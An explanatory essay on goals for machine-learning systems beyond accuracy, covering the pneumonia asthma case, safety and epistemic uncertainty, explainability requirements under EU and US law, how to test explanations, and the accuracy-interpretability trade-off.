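# Design goals for machine-learning systems beyond accuracy: explainability, safety and human compatibility

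## What accuracy leaves out, and the goals added to it

Machine learning fits a mathematical model to data so that a computer can do a task for which nobody has written out the rules. A learned system is any system that gets its behaviour from such a model, for example a bank's program for scoring loan applicants, a hospital's tool for estimating which patients are in danger, or a chatbot. Designers have mostly judged these systems by their accuracy, the share of cases a model gets right on data not used to train it. They now also want a system to be safe, to suit the people it serves and works beside, and to be explainable, meaning that people can get reasons for its outputs that they understand and that are true of the system. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists safety and explainability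 alongside security, privacy and fairness, and warns that pursuing one of these properties often means giving up some of another.

### Training and the test score

Take a hospital that wants to know which of its pneumonia patients are likely to die. For each past patient $i$ it has a list of features $x_i$, such as age, heart rate and laboratory results, and an outcome $y_i$, death or survival. A model is a function $h$ that turns features into a prediction. The designer chooses a loss function $L$, a number that grows as the prediction moves away from the recorded outcome; the squared difference $(h(x)-y)^2$ is a common choice. Training is then a search, within some family of candidate functions, for the one with the smallest average loss over the $m$ patients on record. Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016), in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, call that average by its standard name, the empirical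 risk. Written out, it is

$$\hat{R}(h)=\frac{L(h(x_1),y_1)+L(h(x_2),y_2)+\dots+L(h(x_m),y_m)}{m}.$$

The hospital cares about the expected loss over future patients. Nobody can compute this because the distribution those patients come from is unknown, so the average loss over past patients is used instead. The law of large numbers justifies this substitution only if past and future patients are independent draws from the same distribution.

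A flexible model can push its average loss close to zero by memorising the examples. Designers therefore hold back part of the data, train on the rest, and score the finished model on the held-back part. For a rare outcome, the share of correct answers is a crude score. If 11% of patients die, a model that predicts survival for everybody is right 89% of the time. Medical researchers usually prefer the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died above a randomly chosen one who lived. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Either score will expose memorising, but not a fault shared by the training and held-back data.

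### The asthma rule

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project that ran into such a fault. Several institutions wanted to predict a pneumonia patient's probability of death so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks, which pass the features through layers of learned weights that are hard to interpret, did best. On one dataset their AUC was 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, which adds up one weight per feature. On another dataset their lead was about 0.02.

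Another team on the project was training a system that produced readable if-then rules but was less accurate than the networks. One of its rules stated that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. Doctors regard asthma as a serious danger in pneumonia. Caruana (2017) recalls in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that when the researchers showed doctors the rule, they thought it over and said the pattern was probably real. Asthmatic patients notice breathing trouble early and get to care quickly. Hospitals usually admitted them at once, often straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

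The rule described the records correctly but was backwards as a guide to whom to send home, since the low death rate depended on the care that the model's advice would have withdrawn. The test score could not reveal this because the test patients had been treated in the same way as the training patients. In the dataset that Caruana and colleagues later reused, with 9,847 patients for training and 4,352 for testing, the asthmatic patients in both parts had come through the same hospitals and received the same intensive care. A model that rated them low-risk was therefore right about them in the test as well, and scored better for it. Exposing the problem would have required data on asthmatic patients whom doctors left without that care, and nobody could ethically run that experiment.

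The fault came to light because a weaker model was readable, so a doctor could check its rule against medical knowledge. Nobody saw the fault in the neural network, but the researchers inferred that it had learned the same pattern from the same data. They knew several ways to correct the network for asthma, but decided against using it because it might have learned similar patterns that they had no way to find. For example, if pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, the network might have learned to send them home. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. That model had the asthma fault too, but the fault was a single weight with the wrong sign, which was easy to change.

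Two decades later the worry turned out to have been reasonable. Caruana and colleagues fitted a generalized additive model with pairwise interactions to one of the old datasets. Its form is

$$g(E[y])=\beta_0+\sum_j f_j(x_j)+\sum_{i\neq j}f_{ij}(x_i,x_j)$$

where each $f_j$ is a curve for one feature, each $f_{ij}$ is a surface for a pair of features, and $g$ converts the predicted probability into log-odds so that the contributions simply add. A reader can inspect every term as a graph or a heat map. The pneumonia model had 56 of them. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, and so did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which the rule system of the 1990s had missed. Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause, earlier and more aggressive care, though they had not confirmed it. An expert can delete such a term, or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk, and leave the other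 terms as they are.

The graphs in this model show only what the model computes. Caruana and colleagues point out that adding or removing a feature and retraining would change the graphs of features correlated with it, so nobody should read the graphs as showing causes. The asthma term is also wrong only for certain uses. Caruana observes that an insurer that wants to set aside money for the care of patients who will survive would do better with the term left in. The model was a poor match for its intended use, and neither the loss function nor the AUC accounts for that use.

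### Why people ask for reasons

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) makes a general argument for explanation, based on the observation that people want more from a learned system than good performance on its task and cannot fully specify some of what they want. For example, engineers cannot list every test that a semi-autonomous car must pass, and banks cannot list every confounding factor that might make a credit score discriminatory. Engineers cannot train a system to optimise a criterion that nobody can fully specify, or verify by testing that the system meets it. But if the system can give its reasons, a person can judge whether they are sound in light of the criterion, including its unwritten parts.

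They call this gap incompleteness and distinguish it from ordinary uncertainty. Several sensors may leave a missile's position uncertain, but engineers can quantify the error and reason with it. Incompleteness produces a bias of unknown size because the problem was set up wrongly or only in part. In the asthma case, ten times as many records from the same hospitals would have narrowed the error bars around the asthma term, but the term would have been just as wrong for deciding whom to admit.

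Doshi-Velez and Kim find incompleteness in five situations. A scientist wants knowledge but has no formula for what counts as knowledge. A complex system has more ways to fail than anyone can list. A lender wants fairness but cannot fully express it in code. A designer trains a system on a proxy goal, such as lowering cholesterol, that ignores whether patients will keep taking the drug. The last situation is a trade-off between two goals, such as privacy and prediction quality. It fits the pattern less neatly, because both goals may be well defined, and what is missing is knowledge of how much of one must be given up for the other, or a rule for weighing them.

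High stakes alone do not make an explanation necessary. Lives can depend on aircraft collision avoidance, yet Doshi-Velez and Kim list it among the systems that need no explanation, because long study and use have validated it. Sorting letters by postal code doesn't need one either.

The argument shows why people would want reasons, but not that the reasons will be useful once given. The asthma rule was useful because it accurately described the rule system's own computation and because it reached doctors who knew something the data lacked. If either condition had been missing, the same sentence could have reassured people instead. Doshi-Velez and Kim claim only that explanations can "assist" in checking the other criteria, and they complain that researchers mostly judge whether a model is interpretable on sight, with no agreed way to measure interpretability.

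### Safety

Varshney and Alemzadeh, drawing on older branches of engineering, define safety as reducing the risk and epistemic uncertainty of harms. An unwanted outcome is a harm when its severity for people passes some threshold, so a surgical robot that slips raises a safety problem but a spam filter that loses an email does not. Risk is the expected severity of outcomes when their probabilities are known. Epistemic uncertainty is a lack of knowledge that could be remedied in principle but perhaps not in practice, and it includes cases where the probabilities are unknown.

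Minimising average loss reduces risk in this sense, at least where the loss reflects harm to people, but it does little about the unknown. The training examples may come from a different distribution than the cases the system will handle. They may also be missing from whole regions of the possible inputs, where predictions depend only on the shape of the chosen model family. Varshney and Alemzadeh encountered both problems in a project to predict which IBM employees would resign. Some features predicted well only because an acquisition had bound certain employees to stay for a fixed period, a pattern that would soon lapse. The team found this because they had insisted on readable rules. One employee in Australia had gone 17 years without a promotion, and nobody else in the data was similar. Varshney and Alemzadeh recommend that the system leave such cases to a person. The number of predictions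 also matters. An advertising system makes billions, so its average loss will be close to its expected loss, but a system that makes only a few may do far worse than its expected loss on the people it judges.

Some decision theorists would reject this distinction because they think probabilities can express any uncertainty. Varshney and Alemzadeh acknowledge that view but keep the distinction. The disagreement matters little here, because even someone who assigns a probability to everything needs one for the possibility that these records mislead us about asthmatic patients at home, and fitting a model to the records does not supply it.

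Their definition is broader than the one NIST takes from an international standard, under which a system is safe if it does not endanger life, health, property or the environment "under defined conditions". A pneumonia model could meet NIST's definition for every condition its makers had thought to define and still endanger patients they had not considered, such as the pregnant patients the researchers worried about.

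### Human compatibility

The phrase "human compatible" covers two different demands. One concerns what a machine pursues. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* that his field has worked from a "standard model" in which people fix an objective and the machine finds the best way to achieve it. Outside games and laboratories, he argues, people can seldom state their objectives completely and correctly, and a more capable machine will pursue a wrong objective more effectively. His example is the software that selects posts on social media. Its makers set it to maximise clicks, and one way to get more clicks is to change users until they click more predictably. Russell proposes three principles in place of the standard model:

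1. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible.
2. At the outset the machine is uncertain what those preferences are.
3. Its evidence about them comes, in the end, from what people do.

The second principle, that the machine is unsure of the objective, is the most important. A machine can learn from a person's objection to what it is doing only if its objective isn't already fixed. Russell adds that the uncertainty makes a difference only while people keep revealing what they want. If no further evidence could ever arrive, the machine could average over the possible objectives and treat the result as a fixed one, as in the standard model. He and his colleagues use models called assistance games to study how people reveal what they want.

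The other demand is that machines behave in ways people can anticipate and fit their own actions to. A machine can meet either demand without meeting the other. A robot with exactly the same goals as its co-worker may still reach across the bench when no human would, and a lift is entirely predictable even though it does not represent its passengers' wishes at all. Accuracy on held-back data does not measure whether a machine meets either demand. NIST asks that accuracy measures take account of people and machines working as a team, which is a step towards the behavioural demand.

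### Explainability

*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), another NIST publication, divides explainability into four parts. The system must supply some evidence or reason for its output. The intended audience must be able to understand it. The explanation must correctly reflect how the system arrived at the output, which many researchers call faithfulness. The system should also operate only within the conditions it was built for, and only when its confidence is high enough. Understanding and faithfulness need separate tests, because a clear explanation can be false. Phillips and colleagues also distinguish the accuracy of an explanation from the accuracy of a decision, since a system can faithfully describe how it reached a wrong answer or give a made-up reason for a right one.

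An explanation can come from the model itself or from a separate method. An interpretable model, such as a short decision tree or the additive pneumonia model, is simple or structured enough that people can follow its computation. Post-hoc methods explain a trained model that nobody can follow directly. LIME, a widely used post-hoc method, feeds the opaque model many slight variations on one case, records the outputs, and fits a simple model to them. The simple model then shows which features mattered near that case.

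Under the definition of safety above, interpretable models differ greatly from post-hoc explanations. Varshney and Alemzadeh count interpretable models as a form of inherently safe design, comparable to filling an airship with something other than hydrogen, because a person can find the harmful pattern and remove it. They don't count post-hoc explanations, because the explanation "is not the decision rule" that makes the predictions. They also concede that restricting the choice of models may reduce accuracy somewhat on the usual tests.

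### Conflicts, and designs that are merely bad

Whether that cost is real in a given case depends on which designs are available. Three of the models that Caruana and colleagues trained on the pneumonia data will serve as an illustration. Logistic regression had an AUC of 0.843, and a reader has only a list of weights to follow. The additive model reached 0.857, at the price of 56 graphs and heat maps. A random forest, which pools the predictions of a great many decision trees and which nobody can read as a whole, reached 0.846. Anyone who cares about accuracy and readability, in whatever proportion, should prefer the additive model to the random forest, because it is better on both. Between the additive model and logistic regression there is a choice to make: more accuracy or less to read. (The margins are small, and another sample of patients might reorder them.)

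The trade-off frontier, or Pareto front, is the set of designs in which no goal can improve without another getting worse. In this group of three, the additive model and logistic regression are on it and the random forest is not. *ASP-Assisted Symbolic Regression* (2025), a paper on recovering the equations of fluid flow from data, places a model on the frontier if no other model has both lower complexity and lower error. This test is slightly too loose, since it admits a model that could be simplified without increasing its error.

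Two goals conflict only for designs on the frontier, where improving on one means losing some of the other. Any other design can be improved on one goal without loss on the other, and often on both. One better model is enough to show that a design is off the frontier, but proving that the goals conflict requires showing that no untried model would do better.

In *Genetic Generalized Additive Models*, Shankar and Cohen (2026) improved accuracy and simplicity together up to a point, beyond which more simplicity reduced accuracy. They predicted Californian house prices with additive models and used a genetic algorithm, which recombines and mutates a population of candidates, to search for models with low error and low complexity. Their baseline gave every feature a flexible curve. In all five runs, the most accurate model from the search had lower error and lower complexity than the baseline.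 In one run, the error fell from 0.667 to 0.655, in units of $100,000, and the complexity score fell from 0.438 to 0.239. The compromise model from the same run cut complexity further, to 0.143, but its error rose to 0.675, above the baseline's. The complexity score is a proxy that combines the width of the model's confidence intervals with the share of features in use, and Shankar and Cohen did not check whether people understood the simpler models any better.

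How well a design rates can also depend on which goals are considered. In *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018) study rules for admitting applicants to a college, a job or a loan. In their model, a simple rule sorts applicants into cells by a few features and gives everyone in a cell the cell's average score. They prove that when one group is disadvantaged, some more complex rule always improves both the quality of those admitted and the share from the disadvantaged group. For example, a college that ignores essays to keep its ranking simple shuts out disadvantaged applicants with excellent essays. The proof works by finding a cell that contains such applicants, or advantaged applicants who fall below the cell's average, and splitting them off.

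Every simple rule of this kind is therefore off the frontier when only quality and equity count. If simplicity is also a goal, the rule may be back on the frontier, because improving it makes it more complicated. Under these assumptions, a regulator who demands simple rules for the sake of fairness would be giving up fairness for readability. The proof applies only to rules that are simple by its definition. A model that keeps every feature and adds up one curve for each, as the pneumonia model does, is readable without lumping distinguishable people together in that way.

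## How explainability became a requirement that can be tested

In engineering, a requirement is a property that a system must have, stated so that a test can show whether the system has it. Accuracy is easy to state this way, but explainability was not when research funders and lawmakers began asking for it around 2016. Engineers, regulators and judges have since been working out what would count as meeting the demand.

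### A research aim and a disputed right

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) announced its explainable-AI programme in 2016 and funded research teams from 2017 to 2021. It wanted methods that kept the accuracy of opaque models while letting users understand a system, trust it to the right degree and manage it well. The teams had to test their explanations on people and measure whether the explanations satisfied them, improved their understanding of the system and helped them do their tasks better. A funder can use such measures to compare teams without deciding how much explainability is enough, but someone has to decide that when a law creates a right to explanation.

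The EU adopted its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in 2016 and applied it from May 2018. Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Where a contract or the person's consent permits such a decision, the person may demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the outcome. Article 15 entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Recital 71 mentions an explanation of the decision, but neither article does. The recital is part of the preamble, so it guides how the articles are interpreted but creates no duties.

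In 2017, Doshi-Velez and Kim assumed that European law would soon require explanations. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued the same year that it would not, because lawmakers had kept explanations out of the binding text and Article 15 promised only a general account of how a system works. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied that information is meaningful only if the person receiving it can use it, for example to contest a decision, so the articles did amount to a right to explanation. The dispute mattered to designers because a company can write a general account once and post it on its website, but the system itself has to produce the reasons for each decision.

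### The Austrian phone contract

The Court of Justice of the European Union took up the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-rating company, found her not creditworthy. When she asked how the company had reached that result, it told her that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data about her equally. The result it sent her suggested that she was creditworthy. An Austrian court found in 2019 that the company had not told her enough. The authority enforcing that ruling then decided that the company had complied, although it had given her no further information. The next court to hear the case asked the Court of Justice what the company had to do.

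The Court of Justice held that Article 15 gives her "a genuine right to an explanation" of both the mechanism and the result in her case. The company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", concisely and in plain language, so that she can understand which of her data it used. It must do this even if the calculation is complicated. Sending her the formula or a detailed account of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, which researchers call a counterfactual explanation.

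The judgment comes close to specifying a test. An explanation has to be intelligible to the customer and faithful to the calculation, and the Court said its main purpose is to let her express her view and contest the decision. Intelligibility alone would be too weak a standard, because the "equal weight" statement was short and easy to read but did not account for the refusal. The Court said that if the real assessment differed from the result she received, the company must explain how it reached the real one.

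However, a customer who receives a concise explanation usually cannot check it. In the Vienna case, the court-appointed expert wanted the customer to receive the formula, her value on each factor, the intervals within which different data earn the same value, and a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers. Dun & Bradstreet objected that these details were trade secrets. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a company that makes this claim must give the disputed material to the data-protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the customer may see. A national rule that normally denies access whenever a trade secret is at stake, as Austria's did, conflicts with the GDPR. So although the customer can tell whether an explanation is clear, an authority with access to the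 formula is better placed to check that it is true.

The right covers only decisions that a machine makes alone, but a lender cannot easily avoid it by having a clerk sign the refusal. In December 2023, in an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it.

### Reasons for refusal in the United States

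Since the 1970s, American lenders have had to give reasons for denying credit, whether a person or a model makes the decision. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender that turns down a consumer to state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. The lender may not simply write that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score. Under the official commentary on the rule, a lender that uses a scoring system must name factors that the system scored, and may not omit a principal one because the applicant might not understand its relevance. The commentary also says that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

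These rules require explanations to be faithful, but they require less content than the Court of Justice does. A lender can cite "length of residence" without saying how or why it counted against the applicant, such as whether the residence was too short or by how much. The applicant can use such a letter to spot a wrong entry if the lender also lets her see the entry, but she cannot tell what change would have been enough for approval.

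### The AI Act and its postponement

Most of the duties in the EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, concern high-risk systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness. Article 13 requires providers to make these systems transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires effective oversight by people who can interpret the output correctly and stay aware that they may be tempted to rely on it too much. Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and requires providers to declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. The Act does not require a similar figure for how well people can interpret the output.

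Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people the right to ask a deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of a high-risk system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The right applies when the deployer bases the decision on the system's output, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on the person, and the person believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. It is broader than Article 22 of the GDPR because it includes decisions in which a human makes the final choice. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right.

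Most of this is not yet enforceable. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since 27 July 2026, amended *Article 113* of the Act so that the sections containing Articles 13 to 15 apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses on the Act's list, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems covered by product-safety law. The National Law Review includes credit assessment among the uses moved to the 2027 date. A pneumonia tool sold as a medical device would fall under the 2028 date if it counts as high-risk.

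Article 86 is in a different chapter, and the amendment keeps the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026 for provisions without their own date, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). But Article 86 may have little effect for now, because it applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk are among those postponed. As of October 2026, a refused applicant in the EU can rely more safely on the GDPR than on Article 86.

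The European Union attributed the delay partly to late technical standards, which providers had expected to use as guidance on how to comply. Under the amendment, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, some systems count as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 if they satisfy certain conditions of a separate EU cybersecurity law. Providers still have little specific guidance on explainability. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) finds no universally applicable definition or development guide, and cites an earlier analysis of the Act that judged its provisions too abstract to yield specific measures.

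NIST's risk framework, published in January 2023, is voluntary and sets no pass marks either. It lists explainability and safety separately among seven characteristics of a trustworthy system, so NIST does not treat explainability merely as a means to safety. Where two characteristics conflict, as interpretability and privacy may, NIST leaves each organisation to resolve the conflict openly, taking the setting into account. It treats risks of death or serious injury as the most urgent to manage, but this does not rank safety above explainability in every case, since a loan model may carry no such risk.

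### From a slogan to a specification

Software engineers began working on a definition of explainability in 2019. In *Explainability as a Non-Functional Requirement*, Köhl, Baum and colleagues (2019) complained that people who demand explainability often don't make clear what they mean, and set out to make it something a specialist could specify, verify and eventually certify. A non-functional requirement constrains how well or in what manner a system does its job, such as a limit on response time. Their template, which *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice* (2025) reproduces, has blanks for the target group, the context, the thing to be explained and the aspect of it that matters. On this view, a system can be explainable only relative to these details. *Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems* (2019) adds that an explanation that exists only in theory is not enough, because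 the system itself, another program or a human expert must be able to produce it.

In a 2020 study, Chazette and Schneider identified six sources for filling in the blanks: users' needs, cultural values, corporate values, laws and norms, the domain, and the constraints of the project. Chazette, Brunotte and Speith (2021) report that result in *Exploring Explainability*, where they also use 229 papers and two workshops with experts to compile a catalogue of 57 other qualities that explainability can affect. Safety is one of them. Explanations can help a system meet safety standards, but may distract a user at a critical moment. They can also expose a system to attack or gaming, slow it down and reveal trade secrets. Most entries give only the direction of the effect, so an engineer can use the catalogue to check for possible conflicts but not to judge how severe they are.

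Engineers disagree about what kind of requirement explainability is. *Towards Explainability as a Functional Requirement* (Habiba, Bogner and Wagner, 2024) proposes treating it as something the system does rather than a quality of how the system does it. Both descriptions seem to fit the refused loan. Sending a letter with reasons is a function, and a tester can check that the letter was sent. How many readers understand the letter is a matter of quality, which is much harder to check.

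For *Non-functional Requirements for Machine Learning*, Habibullah and Horkoff (2021) interviewed ten industry practitioners, who thought such qualities important but could offer few well-established ways to identify or measure them. The sample was small, and the researchers found some of the participants through their own contacts. But four years later, *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice* also finds no standard practice for working out what explanations end users need.

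### A refused loan as a test case

Suppose a bank's scoring system refuses a loan, and the bank wants to know whether its refusal letters explain the decision. The bank has to decide who is asking for an explanation, what they are asking about, how much time is allowed, and what score counts as a pass.

An applicant, a regulator and a developer would want different things explained. Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish local explanations, which give the reasons for one decision, from global ones, which describe a model's general patterns. The applicant needs a local explanation. A regulator looking for discrimination needs a global one, because a thousand refusal letters might each look reasonable even if the pattern across them does not. People also have different amounts of time to read an explanation. A nurse at a bedside has moments, an investigator can spend hours, and the applicant might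 have ten minutes at home with no adviser.

The purpose named by the Court of Justice suggests what to measure. An applicant who is to contest a refusal must be able to notice when it rests on a mistake. So let the bank plant one. It invents an applicant who pays €500 a month on existing debts, enters €900 in the file by "mistake", and lets the system refuse the loan. The letter states that the file shows debt payments of €900 and that the system would have approved the loan at €600 or less. Each test reader receives the letter and a sheet with the invented applicant's true finances. The requirement could then read:

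> At least 80% of adults who might apply for such a loan must find the wrong entry that caused the refusal within ten minutes of opening the letter.

The 80% and the ten minutes are invented for this example, and the bank would have to justify its own figures. The pass mark for a sample must also be higher than the requirement. If exactly 80% of the population could find the error, a random sample of 100 readers would still produce 87 or more successes about 5% of the time. The bank should therefore require at least 87 successes out of 100 if it wants to keep the risk of passing an inadequate letter to about 5%. It also needs a comparison group whose letter states only that the score was too low. If 85 of those readers find the error anyway, by comparing the file with the sheet, the explanation has contributed little.

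The bank must check separately whether the letter is true. It changes the debt entry to €600, leaves the rest of the file alone and runs the model again. If the result is still a refusal, the letter is false, even if readers understood it. This check needs no readers, so the bank can run it on every letter before posting it.

Published definitions differ on where the pass mark should lie. As Leue and colleagues report, Köhl and colleagues count something as an explanation only if it makes any representative member of the target group understand. Read strictly, that allows no failures among people with the group's typical background. Leue and colleagues prefer to say that an explanation "contributes to" understanding, because people usually explain things to each other in several exchanges. Under that wording, a letter that raises the success rate from 40% to 45% might qualify. Their definition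 suits a conversation better than a letter, since an applicant reading a letter cannot ask follow-up questions. They also conclude that a definition should include the correctness of the explanation, which is covered here by the check on the model.

### Three levels of evaluation

The planted error is a compromise between realism and cost. Doshi-Velez and Kim sort evaluations into three levels, which can be used to describe what this compromise gives up.

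Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations with real users doing the real task. The bank would study people it had refused and see whether the letters helped them find real errors or uncover discrimination. It could not ethically plant mistakes in their files, but it might audit a random sample of refusals to learn how many rest on wrong data, then count how many of those the applicants successfully disputed. Doshi-Velez and Kim insist on comparing automatic explanations with ones that people write. If an experienced loan officer's letters lead to twice as many successful disputes, the automatic letters have room to improve, whatever their score on an easier test. Such studies are slow and expensive, and real errors may be so rare that the bank would wait years for enough of them.

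In human-grounded evaluation, people do a simplified task that keeps the essence of the real one. The planted-error test is of this kind if the readers are paid volunteers with nothing at stake. Doshi-Velez and Kim list three other designs. Readers can choose the better of two explanations. They can predict what the model will do from an explanation and a new file. Or they can see a file, the explanation and the decision, and say what would have to change for a different decision. Choosing the better explanation is the easiest design to run but the riskiest to rely on, because readers may well prefer a fluent false account to an awkward true one. Predicting the model's output tests whether readers understand the model even where it is wrong, which matters for catching its mistakes. For the loan letter, the question about what would have to change is too easy, because the answer is printed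 in the letter.

Functionally-grounded evaluation uses no human participants. The evaluator measures a stand-in for explanation quality, such as the depth of a decision tree or the number of reasons in a letter. This is easy to repeat for every new version of the model, but evaluators need evidence that the stand-in tracks explanation quality. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this level most appropriate once human experiments have validated the kind of model in question, though they also allow it when a method is immature or experiments on people would be unethical. The four-reason advice in American credit law is a stand-in of this kind. A bank could test it by giving some readers letters with two reasons and others letters with eight, then counting the planted errors each group finds.

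The levels of evaluation are useful only if results at one predict results at another. To find out whether they do, Doshi-Velez and Kim propose a large table with real tasks as rows, explanation methods as columns, and measured performance on the task in each cell. Researchers could then use statistical methods to find features that make tasks alike, such as time pressure or the reader's expertise, and predict which method would suit a new task. Doshi-Velez and Kim acknowledge that each cell would need its own expensive study. Until enough of the table is filled in, a bank that approves its letters based only on the number of reasons they give is only assuming that this number predicts how well the letters work for their readers.

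### When testing is enough

None of this shows that every learned system needs an explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim exempt aircraft collision avoidance because it has been studied and used for a long time. It is a strong counterexample because a pilot who stopped to read the reasons for an instruction would lose the seconds needed to act on it. Requiring every high-stakes system to explain itself to its user could therefore make collision avoidance more dangerous.

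Collision avoidance has features that make testing unusually informative. Engineers can define failure in advance, as two aircraft passing closer than a stated distance. The system depends on a few physical quantities, such as distance and altitude, and the physics does not change from year to year. Engineers can also run enormous numbers of simulated encounters. They need to, because tests establish a low failure rate only slowly. If each encounter independently fails with probability $p$, the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ encounters is $(1-p)^n$. To rule out a rate of one in a million with 95% confidence, $n$ must be large enough to bring that chance down to 5%:

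$$(1-10^{-6})^n\leq 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\geq\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-10^{-6})}\approx 3{,}000{,}000.$$

Three million encounters without a failure would do, provided that they resemble the encounters in the sky.

Tests also have to include the people involved. Doshi-Velez and Kim describe collision avoidance as working without human intervention, but on most airliners the system tells the pilots to climb or descend, and the pilots carry out the instruction. Over Überlingen in Germany in 2002, the system told one crew to climb while the air-traffic controller told them to descend. They obeyed the controller and hit an aircraft whose crew was descending on its own system's instruction, killing 71 people. An explanation of the algorithm would not have helped in the time available. The crew needed a clear rule about which instruction to follow, and testing the software alone could not have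 shown whether they had one.

The pneumonia model did not meet one of the conditions for relying on tests, because its test records did not match how hospitals planned to use it. The loan model is difficult to test for other reasons. A lender can count defaults among the people it approves, but it usually cannot learn whether those it refused would have repaid, and it has no complete definition of an unfair refusal to test against. Even if it solved both problems, it would still have to give the applicant an explanation. The Court of Justice tied the right to an explanation to the applicant's ability to contest the decision, and she cannot tell from a low error rate across all applicants whether her own file contains an error.

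Testing can replace an explanation when engineers can state which failure matters, when the tests closely match the conditions of use and there are enough of them given the harm a failure could cause, and when nobody is separately entitled to an explanation. Even then, testing may replace the explanation for only one audience. A pilot with seconds to act needs an instruction, but an engineer investigating a near miss has months and must find out why the system gave that instruction.

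## What an interpretable model costs in accuracy

A bank that owes refused applicants an explanation could use a scoring model simple enough for people to read. Many designers assume such a model would make more mistakes than a complex one. They have some grounds, because the best-known recent advances in recognising images, transcribing speech and producing text came from neural networks with so many weights that nobody can follow their computation.

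### The claimed trade-off

*Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Crook, Schlüter and Speith, 2023) describes the trade-off as the assumption that, for some real-world tasks, increasing a model's performance necessarily decreases its explainability, and vice versa. Performance here means accuracy or any other score on the task.

The words "for some" limit this claim, so a single task on which the goals conflict would prove it, and a long list of tasks on which readable models do well cannot refute it. But the word "necessarily" makes even one such conflict hard to prove, because it has to hold along the trade-off frontier, which may include models that nobody has tried.

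Crook and colleagues give several reasons to expect a conflict between accuracy and interpretability. A larger model has more to read. A node in a decision tree tests a named feature, whereas a neural network spreads a concept over many units. In a linear score, a feature's contribution doesn't depend on the other features, but in a network the effect of an applicant's income may depend on everything else in the file.

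Grote and Buchholz, in *Shaking up the dogma*, add that a trade-off exists only if the choice is hard, meaning that each option is better in some relevant respect. They think designers can resolve the conflict between accuracy and interpretability without appeal to moral values once they have specified where and why they will use a model. That is plausible for a scientist who wants to learn how something works, but less so for a lender, whose purposes include treating applicants acceptably, because specifying that purpose already involves a moral choice.

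### Rudin's reply

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, rejected the assumption in a 2019 paper that told designers to stop explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead. From the account that Crook and colleagues give, her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People cannot directly follow the computation of a black box such as a large neural network.
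2. Methods that explain a black box after training are unfaithful to it, incomplete, and unhelpful in most settings.
3. Designers can make simple models more accurate by studying the data and building better features from it.
4. An interpretable model can exploit any pattern that a black box needs in order to predict well.
5. For any given task, the models that are almost as accurate as the best one typically include a simple one.
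6. So designers facing high-stakes decisions should build interpretable models, and will usually lose little or no accuracy by doing so.

Crook and colleagues accept the first premise. The second is about post-hoc explanation and could be false without affecting how much accuracy an interpretable model loses. The claim about accuracy depends on premises 3, 4 and 5. Premise 5 is that a good simple model exists, premise 3 is a way to find it, and premise 4 is that the main reason for doubting its existence is wrong.

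Rudin, as quoted by Grote and Buchholz, defines an interpretable model as one whose form is constrained so that it is useful to someone or obeys what people know about the structure of the domain. By this definition, a model can be interpretable without being short. A credit model in which more debt can never improve the score would satisfy such a constraint, however many features it had.

### The set of near-best models

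Premise 5 can be stated mathematically. Let $F$ be the family of models under consideration, $L(f)$ the loss of model $f$, and $f^*$ the model with the smallest loss. For a tolerance $e$ chosen by the designer, the set of near-best models is

$$R(e)=\{f\in F : L(f)\leq L(f^*)+e\}.$$

The Rashomon set is the group of models in a family that are nearly as accurate as the best one. It is named after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of one event. Researchers measure its size by the Rashomon ratio, the share of the family that falls inside the set.

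A large set is more likely to contain a simple model. Suppose the models are points in a space, and every point is within some distance $d$ of a simple model. If $R(e)$ contains a ball of radius $d$, then it also contains the simple model nearest to the ball's centre. A small set could fit into a gap between simple models and contain none.

Noise can enlarge the set of models that are about equally accurate. Whether a borrower repays may depend on whether she loses her job next year, which no file records. If such events cause most defaults, even the best model cannot do much better than a rough one, and many different rough models will do about equally well.

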